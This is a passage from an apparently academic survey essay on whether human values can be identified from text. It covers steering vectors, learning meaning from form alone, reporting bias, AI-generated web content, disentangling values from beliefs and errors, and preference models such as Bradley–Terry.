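Researchers also look for values by changing a model's activations. They replace the activations $h$ at some layer with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction called a steering vector, to make the output more polite or more honest, for instance. They usually compute $v$ as the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A vector that makes the output more honest may not be the model's honesty direction.

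Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are not unique. Adding a vector $v$, scaled by a small $\alpha$, to a model's activations changes the output by approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each activation. If a direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0=0$, then $v+v_0$ has the same effect as $v$ under this approximation. They add that independence between traits, sparse vectors, data from several environments or consistency across layers could restore uniqueness.

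The argument is sound if such a $v_0$ exists, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't show that it does. The matrix $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ would need to have no effect for any prompt. They expect many such directions because a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways, but they don't count them.

Their experiment doesn't settle the matter. They steered two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards formality, politeness and humour, and then added a random perpendicular direction to each steering vector. The outputs scored almost the same. In the larger set of runs, the perpendicular direction alone scored between 96% and 101% as high as the real vector. This could mean that almost any direction works, but the formality scores stayed between about 0.89 and 0.96 at every strength they tried, including zero. The original vector may have hardly changed the output, in which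 case a random one would be expected to do equally well. There is firmer support for ignored directions at the last layer, where Marconato and colleagues describe exactly which parts of a representation don't affect predictions.

### Writers, topics or the crowd

Even a perfect version of all these results would leave open what a recovered concept is about. Suppose documents come in two equally common types. In the first type, each passage condemns lying with probability 0.8, and in the second with probability 0.2, independently of the other passages in the document. After one passage that condemns lying, the probability of the first type is 0.8, and the probability that the next passage also condemns lying is

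$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

A well-trained model will predict 68%, and the concept theorem, if it holds, relates the model's embedding to the log probabilities of the two types. The first type might be documents by people who care a great deal about honesty, or articles about a political scandal by writers who care no more about honesty than anyone else. Or the types might be forums with different customs, where each document is a thread and every passage in it has a different author. All three explanations imply the same 68%, and the same probabilities for documents of any length.

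There is some reason to expect language models to mix a writer's values with their style and topic. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that next-token training in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. The two parts share the author's wording and style, so the model should devote some directions in its representations to these features. The argument is heuristic, but it applies equally to the writer's values, the topic and anything else that persists through a document.

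Labels could help choose a direction in the representation. People could mark which texts express concern for honesty, then use a linear classifier to look for the matching direction. Under the conditions of the all-or-none theorem, equivalent models would give the same answer. As with filtered corpora, though, the classifier would find whatever the labels track. The theorems guarantee that models with the same predictions share certain structure, but they don't distinguish a direction for honesty from a direction for writing about honesty.

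## Does text carry enough information about what writers mean?

A reader can learn about a writer's values from "I could never lie to my sister" only because the reader already knows what the words mean. A system that learns from text alone has to work out the meanings from that text too. If text doesn't determine what sentences mean, it can hardly determine what their writers value.

### Learning meaning from assertions

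*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from computer code, where programmers often write assertions, which are lines stating that two expressions have the same value. Ordinary sentences can also equate two expressions, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns." The paper considers a learner that can ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context, which is more help than any corpus would give. The learner must then represent each expression so that someone else can decide, without asking further questions, whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

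This is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, just as 2+6 is always 8. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and records the position of the first one equal to it. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself. Two expressions are equal exactly when they have the same recorded position.

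If context can change an expression's value, the learner may fail. In the paper's example, each program checks whether a number $n$ is less than a secret number $m$. The value of $m$ is fixed within a language but differs between languages, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about every $n$ up to 1,000 and the check was true each time. Then $m$ could be infinite or 1,001, so the check for $n = 1{,}001$ could be true or false. The same problem remains however many questions the learner asks before it settles on a representation.

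This limits what a finite learner can work out, but $m$ is still identifiable. The answers to all possible questions would determine it, since any two secret numbers give different answers to at least one question. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues don't prove that natural language is harder than code, but they expect it to be, partly because a sentence like "That is disgraceful" can depend on something outside the text. Even a successful learner would know only which expressions are equivalent, not what they refer to.

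In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether a real network could learn meaning from text. They trained a model with GPT-2's design on statements that two logical formulas have the same truth value, then used its representations to judge unseen pairs. Accuracy was between 98.8% and 100% in a transparent language, where a symbol's truth value doesn't depend on the surrounding formula. When the surrounding formula could reverse a symbol's truth value, accuracy fell to about 80%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. The model did no better than chance when its training data contained no statements equating a formula with itself, and people rarely write statements like that.

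### Learning meaning from what writers leave out

People's reluctance to state the obvious can itself be informative. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers cooperate by being truthful, informative and brief. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turn this into a model of a writer with beliefs $w$, who produces a text $z$ with probability

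$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)\big).$$

Here $I(z;w)$ is how much the text raises an imagined reader's log probability for the writer's beliefs, $c(z)$ measures the effort of writing the text, for example by its length, and $\alpha$ is the weight on being informative. A sentence that follows from what the reader has already read adds no information.

A sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ if $y$ is true whenever $x$ is. To detect entailment, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen use only the probabilities of texts, with a dollar sign marking the end of a text:

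$$S(x,y) = \log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} - \log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

The first ratio compares how often writers go on from $x$ to $y$ with how often they stop after $x$. The second compares how often they write $y$ twice with how often they stop after writing it once. Repeating $y$ adds no information, so the second ratio depends only on the effort of writing $y$, and subtracting its logarithm keeps long sentences from looking redundant just because they are long. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ adds nothing after $x$ either, so the two ratios are equal and the score is zero.

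Suppose writers repeat "I have a cat" one hundredth as often as they stop after it. The sentence is just as redundant after "I have two cats", so writers also add it there one hundredth as often as they stop. The two ratios are equal, so the score is 0. "One is orange" adds information, so suppose writers add it after "I have two cats" half as often as they stop there, but repeat it one hundredth as often as they stop after it. Its score is then $\log 50$, or about 3.9. Writers never follow "I have two cats" with "I don't have a cat", so that sentence's score is minus infinity.

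The original theorem states that a score of zero occurs only with entailment. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports, from a later erratum, that the score can also be zero when two sentences, $x$ and $y$, nearly contradict each other. Few writers who believe $x$ could truthfully add $y$, but those few would convey a lot by adding it, and the two effects can cancel out.

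The test also requires an enormous amount of text if the observer estimates the probabilities by counting. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that it needs about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21. A language model can assign probabilities to sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its probability for an immediate repetition accurate, because such repetitions are rare.

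The same paper has a more general theorem that doesn't assume Gricean writers. A relation between meanings, such as entailment, can be recovered from the distribution of text exactly when any two assignments of meaning that disagree about the relation give some text different probabilities. The proof is non-constructive, so it doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation, and such a method might not be computable.

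This condition is essentially the definition of identifiability applied to meaning, so it is stronger than Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen suggest. They call it very weak, requiring only that meaning affect what people write "at all", but meaning can affect text without being identifiable from it. For example, how much a writer cares about honesty influences how often they condemn lying, yet someone who cares less but encounters lies more often can produce the same text. The theorem also assumes that the process that turns meanings into text is known, whereas an observer of real writers would have to learn it too.

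### The test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues tested the score on ordinary English, using probabilities from models such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Pythia. People had labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first entailed the second. On four broad datasets, the score distinguished the two kinds of pairs better than chance, but in the wrong direction. Among pairs whose sentences don't contradict each other, entailing pairs should have the lowest scores, but they tended to have higher scores than the rest.

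The predicted direction held for pairs that depended on "and" or "or", and mostly held for pairs involving numbers. It was reversed for quantifiers such as "all" and "some" and for passive sentences. Errors in the models' probabilities could explain the reversal, but on the broad datasets the reversal was clearer in models that predicted text better, which is some evidence against that explanation.

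The more likely problem is the assumption that writers avoid redundancy. Merrill, Wu and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked how often the first five entailed the sixth. After manual checks, the rate ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection. They roughly estimated that a Gricean writer would do this less than 0.005% of the time. About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer calling the oysters disappointing after listing what was wrong with them.

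They considered two changes to the model. In the first, writers repeat themselves in case the reader missed something, but a version of the test that allows for this still came out reversed. In the second, an explanation makes a later conclusion easier to process, so writers add the conclusion even when it follows from what they have already said. This could explain the reversal, but not yet why "and" and "or" behave differently.

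The text contains information about entailment, but an observer who relied on the Gricean model would have interpreted it backwards. When the researchers fitted the score's weights to labelled pairs, the result broadly matched the reversed test. Labels can therefore reveal the right direction, but they are a different kind of data from the text.

### Values that go without saying

The Gricean model has the same implication for values as for cats. Suppose a writer can either state one of her values or say nothing, and stating it would fully convince her readers. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds that she states it are $e^{-c}/q$, where $c$ is the extra cost of the statement and $q$ is the probability readers already give to her holding that value. If $e^{-c}$ is 0.01 and readers are 99% sure that she wants children to be fed, the odds are about 0.01. With the same $c$, if readers think there is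 a 10% chance that she wants zoos closed, the odds are 0.1. She is far more likely to mention zoos, even if she cares much more about hungry children, because the formula doesn't include how much she cares.

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) defines reporting bias as the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) shows a similar pattern for colour, which people are less likely to mention when a thing has one typical colour than when it comes in many.

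How often people mention something still carries some information about how important it is to them. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people mention what they value even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire mention the people and homes lost, but rarely the chipmunks. A count of mentions therefore mixes how much people care about something with how newsworthy it is and how often it occurs.

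The values people express in text vary with the setting. *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews* (2020) sorted 5,851 complaints by Schwartz's ten values and found that 35.3% concerned benevolence and 25.6% self-direction. *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow* (2022) applied the same values to comments on a programming site and found that 270 of 315 complaints concerned hedonism. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) found that justice and helpfulness were among the most frequent values in news, and linked this to what journalists emphasize. These studies cover different people and use different coding methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, it seems more likely that a programming site prompts particular complaints than that programmers care about pleasure above almost everything else.

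More text of the same kind can help identify unstated values, because people reveal them indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" presupposes that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "I read her diary, but only because I was afraid for her life" presupposes that reading someone's diary needs an excuse. Such sentences are rare, but a larger corpus will contain more of them. These sentences are better evidence that a value exists than of how much weight it has.

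Evidence is mixed on whether scale can make up for what people leave unsaid. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models could overcome reporting bias on this task. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on images and captions, which rarely mention what is absent from a picture or what happened before it. Across 32 models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captions, more data and larger models barely improved performance on negation and did not improve it on questions about before and after. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall either.

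Asking people directly worked much better. In Kamath and colleagues' study, 2% of captions contained a relevant negation under ordinary instructions, compared with 52% when the instructions requested negations. Mentions of before and after also rose, from 2% to 44%, although that comparison is less fair because the ordinary instructions had told people not to describe the past or future. Colours may be easier to recover because large general corpora include encyclopedias and other texts that state them. If so, a bigger corpus will reveal an unspoken value only if some of its writers have a reason to mention it.

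### Who writes and what survives

Some people write a lot, and others leave almost no text. Suppose 70% of a population writes and 80% of those writers prize tradition. If an observer knows nothing about the other 30%, the share of the whole population that prizes tradition could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Ten times as much text from the same writers would not narrow that range. Signed text would at least let the observer count each writer once, so that prolific writers don't dominate.

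*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes how four language models from different organizations misrepresented minority scripts, the writing systems of smaller language communities, in the same way. The paper attributes this to five centuries of inequality in who could write about whom, and recommends adding descriptions by the scripts' own users. But the shared errors could also come from overlapping training data. Many developers train on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the bias could lie partly in that archive and not in everything people have written.

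Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Common Crawl's coverage is incomplete and uneven. About three-fifths of its usable pages contain English, which most people in the world don't speak. Adding pages in other languages would help more than adding English ones, but it would still leave out people who never publish anything.

Even what people do write may not survive. If an archive keeps half of all newspaper articles and one letter in a hundred, an observer who knows those rates can give each letter 50 times the weight of an article. Without the rates, the observer can't tell a rarely expressed value from one expressed mostly in letters that someone threw away. If the archive kept no letters, weighting can't restore them. More text from the same archive doesn't solve either problem, though records of what it discarded might.

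Changes in archives and reporting can also look like changes in values. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) warns that a rise in reported damage may reflect changes in reporting rather than more damage. A rise in writing about fairness could likewise mean that people care more about it, that newspapers cover it more, or that more newspapers are now online.

### Writing for an audience

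People also adjust what they express depending on who will read it. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and had a language model rate how strongly each person expressed Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. Using only these ratings, a classifier could match a conversation to the right chat partner or group with twice the odds expected by chance. The differences in ratings also corresponded to differences participants had reported before seeing any results.

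This was a small study, and it doesn't show that people hold different values with different friends. Relationships differ in which topics come up and which positions a person has to defend. Someone may express achievement more to an adviser than to a sister just because they talk about work with the adviser. Koo and colleagues point this out, and they therefore don't treat any one profile as more authentic than the others.

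More messages to the same reader would make that profile more precise but wouldn't reveal how much of it is put on for that reader. Messages to different readers can reveal what the writer changes between readers, but not what the writer exaggerates to everyone. Suppose people write down ratings of their own honesty, and everyone adds 0.2 to look good. A population with a true average of 0.6 then looks the same as a sincere one with an average of 0.8. The observer can still rank the writers correctly, but if some people exaggerate more than others, the ranking may be wrong too. In the extreme case, a writer who always professes the opposite of what they value looks like a sincere writer with the opposite values.

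Private diaries or anonymous posts might reduce the exaggeration, but they would be a different kind of text. Even diarists may write for a future reader or want to think well of themselves.

### Pages written by machines

Some text no longer comes directly from people. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and 2026 and used detectors to look for AI writing. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

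The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links from other sites and 27.5% on the least connected ones. The least connected group includes personal sites and local organizations, where an observer might hope to find people writing in their own voices.

These figures count pages that contain any AI-generated or AI-edited text, so AI's share of the words could be much lower. Pages also differ in how much they reflect the person who made them. If someone asks a model to polish a complaint to the council, the result probably still expresses what they care about. But ten gardening articles that a model writes at their request may reveal little about them beyond a wish to have the articles. The rest comes from the model's training text and its developers' adjustments.

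Collecting more recent web text makes this problem worse as long as the machine-written share keeps rising. An observer could use only pages from before 2022, but would miss any change in people's values since. Detectors with known error rates can help correct an average across many pages, much as Visokay and colleagues do. They are less useful for inferring one person's values, because they can't reliably identify which of that person's sentences a machine wrote.

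## Can values be separated from beliefs and mistakes?

Suppose that a person wrote every sentence in a corpus and that the observer knows what each sentence means. The values behind the sentences can still be uncertain, because people with different values can reach the same opinion if they also hold different beliefs. Imagine two people who write letters against a proposed dam, which would bring their town a benefit of 6. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam will do harm worth 100. The second thinks there is a 50% chance that it will do harm worth 20. Both expect the same harm:

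$$0.1\times100=0.5\times20=10.$$

Both would support the dam if its benefit rose above 10, or if the builders halved the harm. They would disagree if new evidence convinced them both that the chance of harm is 20%. The first would expect a harm of 20 and keep writing letters, while the second would expect a harm of 4 and support the dam. In the lying example, care was multiplied by how often an occasion arose, which an observer could in principle count, but here it is multiplied by a belief, which is as hidden as the value.

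### Probabilities and the worth of outcomes

Decision theorists face the same problem when they try to infer beliefs from choices. Suppose an act leads to outcome $x_s$ if the world is in state $s$. Its expected utility is

$$U=\sum_s p(s)\,u_s(x_s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the person's probability for the state and $u_s$ measures how good each outcome is in that state. An observer can replace $p$ with any other probabilities $q$ that give every state a positive chance, as long as they also multiply each $u_s$ by $p(s)/q(s)$. The sum stays the same for every act, so no number of choices between acts can reveal $p$.

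The usual remedy is to assume that an outcome is equally good in every state. Then someone who would rather win £100 if the dam bursts than £100 if it holds must think the dam is more likely to burst. But if a burst would ruin her house, she might prefer that bet because she would need the money more. Her utility would then be state-dependent, and we couldn't infer from her choice which outcome she thinks is more likely.

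*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) allows for state-dependent utility by adding data on what the person would prefer if the probabilities were different. In the dam example, an observer could ask both writers how large the benefit would have to be if the chance of harm were known to be 50%. The first would require 50 and the second 10. Both currently require 10, so the first must put the chance of harm at 10% and the second at 50%.

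*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. It adds that a related set of axioms by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the extra data are preferences between lotteries whose prizes specify both a state and an outcome.

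Text sometimes contains data of this kind. If the dam's benefit is 6, someone who writes "I'd oppose the dam even if the risk were one in a million" implies that she puts the harm above 6 million. She may be exaggerating, or wrong about what she would do.

Without such data, even a perfectly rational person's beliefs can be ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, show this for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions. They imagine a woman called Karla who would welcome both of two propositions:

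- it will snow in London and she will have a successful career;
- it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career.

Karla's preferences determine only the product of each proposition's probability and utility. Suppose the London proposition has probability 0.3 and utility 1, and the Copenhagen one has probability 0.35 and utility 0.2. If utilities are bounded, we can multiply each proposition's probability by $1+0.5u$, where $u$ is its utility, and divide its utility by the same factor without changing any preference. The probabilities become 0.45 and 0.385, so Karla now seems to think the London proposition is more likely.

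Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the known ways to remove this ambiguity either demand too much of people or require information that behaviour doesn't provide. Leonard Savage's theory, for example, requires people to have preferences about acts that have the same consequence whatever happens, even if a meteorite kills everyone. James Joyce's solution adds facts about which propositions a person finds more likely, and Richard Bradley's adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine". They object that an interpreter who starts from physical facts alone can't get the information Joyce and Bradley add. A reader who already understands the language is in a better position, because people often write down comparisons and conditionals.

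### Interpreting beliefs, desires and words together

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, desires and means. One of Lewis's six constraints on any acceptable interpretation, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. That principle alone would not rule out either explanation of the letters about the dam.

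Lewis's Principle of Charity can separate values from beliefs. It requires that a person's beliefs come from their evidence by roughly the method we would use. If a letter writer has read only studies that put the chance of harm at 10%, we should assume that she believes them, so she must put the harm at 100. But the principle also requires that a person's desires come from roughly the same basic values as ours, and an observer who applies this requirement partly assumes the values they set out to find.

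Donald Davidson, who worked on the same problem, started from the way belief and meaning depend on each other. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what her words mean, and needs to know what her words mean to work out what she believes. Davidson's solution is to hold belief constant by assuming that most of what the speaker holds true is true. In *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), he extends the argument to values and holds that interpreters can't avoid relying on their own evaluations. He doesn't think this makes interpretation subjective, because he thinks we have no concept of what someone's desires are "really" like apart from the best interpretation of them.

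Lewis was confident that the constraints leave little ambiguity. He wrote that if you prove that two different interpretations of Karl's beliefs and desires fit all the known constraints perfectly, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". Lewis took uniqueness on faith and called it his credo. Even if he was right, an observer would need to know the missing constraints.

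### The sign-flipped writer and the indifferent writer

People also make mistakes, and mistakes can make a value look like its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how much an observer can infer about someone who may be irrational in any way. They call the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour the planner. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer's task is to find the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$ behind it, so that

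$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every reward function there is a planner that fits. The proof is to choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. They describe several pairs that any policy allows:

- The sign-flipped pair reverses both parts of the true explanation. The person wants the opposite of what we thought and reliably acts against her own wishes.
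- The indifferent planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants, and comes with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. On this account she never makes a mistake.

A common model of noisy choice shows how the first two work. The probability that someone chooses option A over option B is

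$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more she values A than B, and $\beta$ is how sensitive her choices are to that difference. With $\Delta=1$ and $\beta=2$, she chooses A with probability 0.88. With $\Delta=-1$ and $\beta=-2$, the product is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88, but now she prefers B and tends to pick the option she likes less. An indifferent planner, which this formula doesn't cover, could choose A 88% of the time out of habit.

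Other ambiguities remain even when observers know that a person chooses rationally. Watching that person in enough different environments removes many of those, but not this one, because the policy already specifies what the person would do in every situation.

For text, the planner is part of the mixing function $g$ in $x=g(v,b,c)$. Suppose someone's essays praise honesty. She might value honesty and write sincerely. She might despise honesty but always write the opposite of what she thinks. Or she might not care about honesty and write what people in her position usually write.

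Occasional slips would not reveal that a writer is usually being ironic. If 90% of her essays praise honesty and 10% mock it, she could love honesty and be ironic a tenth of the time, or despise it and be ironic nine-tenths of the time. A change of surroundings would not reveal that a writer is only copying the people around her, either. If she moves to a town where people praise loyalty and starts praising it too, she could be copying them or could have sincerely come to value it.

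The possibility that a writer is only copying convention is a more serious rival explanation than lifelong irony, which is very rare. A lot of writing is conventional, and a reader may learn almost nothing about what a writer cares about from a condolence letter or a company's mission statement.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the ironist can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can be used to compute it, so no such pair can have a much shorter program than the policy itself. The indifferent planner needs only the policy's program and a short instruction to ignore the reward, so its program is close to the minimum length. The program for the sign-flipped pair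 is only two minus signs longer than the true pair's.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can carry out steps such as reversing a sign or taking a maximum. One could design a language in which the program for the true pair is a single character, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" rules this out. Explanations that are all "close to the minimum" length can also differ greatly in weight, because the usual preference for simplicity halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. A difference of ten bits favours the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. This preference hardly helps rule out the sign-flipped pair, because programs that look for the best and worst options are about equally long, and which is shorter depends on the language.

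Simplicity favours the indifferent planner over the true pair only if the true pair contains much more information than the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account of human error would have to specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as an error. In the conference reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer called an earlier formal version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but changed their mind after reading the authors' reply. Another objected that the paper has no data about people.

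Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Penalizing slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, since it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule it out, but not the sign-flipped pair.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and which behaviour is sensible, not that inferring values is hopeless. They call these normative assumptions, because behaviour alone can't confirm them.

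If we make the weak assumption that, more often than not, people choose what they value, then $\beta$ is positive and $\Delta=-1$ is no longer possible in the example. The size of $\Delta$ is still unknown, because $\beta=1$ with $\Delta=2$ fits as well as $\beta=2$ with $\Delta=1$. The assumption also fails where people make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, someone who always means to write to her mother but never does would seem, under this assumption, not to want to write to her.

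Statements of belief help most with the dam. If a letter writer says the risk is 10%, the harm must be 100 to her. But an opponent of the dam has a reason to exaggerate the risk. If she says 50% but believes 10%, the observer will conclude that the harm is 20 to her, a fifth of its real value. The statement is also more text, so the ironist or the copier could have written it.

Psychologists have documented many errors, and researchers have built some of them, such as short-sighted planning, into methods that infer preferences. But even a well-understood error may be impossible to correct for. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the amount people were willing to pay for goods was influenced by an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security number. Suppose people who see the number 10 offer £15 on average for a box of chocolates, and people who see 90 offer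 £31. If the number simply adds a fifth of itself to the offer, the chocolates are really worth £13 to them. If the offer is instead a blend of one-fifth the number and four-fifths the real value, they are worth £16.25. Both rules predict the same offer for every number, so more trials of the same kind couldn't show which rule is correct.

Observing a person in more contexts helps when it shows what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if he had the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. If she glimpsed his cards, we could probably tell which from what she did next. But this assumes that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows. An Alice with the opposite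 goals who always chose the action that served them worst would behave identically in every game.

Another option is to learn people's errors from data instead of specifying them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an early attempt in which a flexible model of the planner starts nearly rational and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They call it promising, but starting the model near rationality is a normative assumption. A model that started nearly anti-rational might well reach the sign-flipped answer.

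Armstrong has also proposed examining the internal process by which a person reaches a decision. In one version of the poker example, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In another, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. She calls in this hand either way, but the process behind the call shows which version of Alice wants money. The theorem does not rule out this approach, because it concerns behaviour alone. However, an observer would need to know what the internal quantities stand for, and Alice's brain does not come with labelled variables. Alice also models what other people want, so the observer would need a way to distinguish her own wishes from theirs.

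Text contains many judgements about other people's motives, such as "He only praised her to get the job." An observer could try to learn people's shared normative assumptions from such remarks, but people don't share these assumptions completely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The observer would also need some assumptions from the start to decide which remarks about motives were sincere.

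### Caring about things that may not exist

Even with the right weights, an observer may not know what the weights apply to. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values are about things in their own picture of the world, such as trees, friends and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. People want others to be happy, not only to look happy. But some of these things may not exist. If a writer cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it's unclear what would satisfy that value.

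Suppose an observer learns from an old pamphlet that its writer cared strongly about punishing witches. To apply that value to the world, the observer has to decide what "witches" refers to. It could be the women the writer's neighbours accused, people who try to harm others by magic, or nobody at all. The pamphlet may be consistent with all three readings, because the writer believed that the accused women were witches and never had to choose between them.

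Wentworth points out that behaviour can leave values undetermined even for a perfectly rational person. Someone may care about people she will never meet and whose lives she can't affect, but nothing she does will show how much. Text has an advantage here, because she can write that she cares about them. Reactions to descriptions of the world can also mislead an observer. People dislike reading about mass killings, so an observer could wrongly infer that they want killings kept out of the news rather than prevented.

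### Correcting for what a judge believes

People who judge texts can also be wrong about what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for this by modelling what the judge believes. They describe each item by the strengths of a few features and assume that the judge's score is

$$\text{score}(o)=\epsilon(o)\cdot r,$$

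where $\epsilon(o)$ lists the features that the judge believes item $o$ to have, and $r$ lists how much she values each feature. What the item is really worth by her own values is $\lambda(o)\cdot r$, where $\lambda(o)$ lists its actual features.

In one of their examples, a person judges four pieces of computer code. To see how the method works, suppose that her values are −5 for a security flaw, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity:

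| Code | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The table shows what she believes, but code D actually has a security flaw that she missed. An observer who ignores her beliefs and uses D's actual features will conclude that she doesn't mind security flaws, because D's score equals the value of its validity alone. An observer who knows her beliefs won't make that error, but can't tell how much she minds flaws, or even whether she likes them, because she never believed she had seen one.

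Lang and Forré then add a piece of code with the same actual features as D, but in this one she notices the flaw. With the values above, she gives it −2, so the observer can work out that a flaw is worth −5 to her, even though she still misjudges D. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the actual feature list of every possible item is a weighted sum of the feature lists she believes items have.

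This result holds only if the observer knows the judge's features and beliefs, which is a strong assumption. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can work if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models but haven't tested this.

They also note that a trivial model always fits. Its only feature is "goodness", and the judge's score is how much goodness she believes an item has. An observer can't specify this model without already knowing what the judge values, so a useful model needs features that are easier to identify than the values. The method also assumes that every score is sincere.

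## What do comparisons between texts add?

Asking people to compare texts removes one problem with plain text. In the lying example, two writers condemned lies equally often because one cared more about honesty and the other came across more lies. If a developer shows both writers the same honest and dishonest replies and asks which is better, both have the same number of occasions to judge. Their choices may still depend on false beliefs or on irrelevant features such as length. The simplest starting point is to set these aside and assume that judges choose by how much they value each text, with some random variation.

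### From votes to rewards

Developers usually analyse such votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, it is the earlier formula for noisy choice, with the judge's sensitivity fixed at 1 and $r$ as the reward:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the rewards are 2 and 1, the judge prefers the first response with probability 0.73. An observer can also recover the reward difference from the votes, because it equals the log odds, and $\log(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1.

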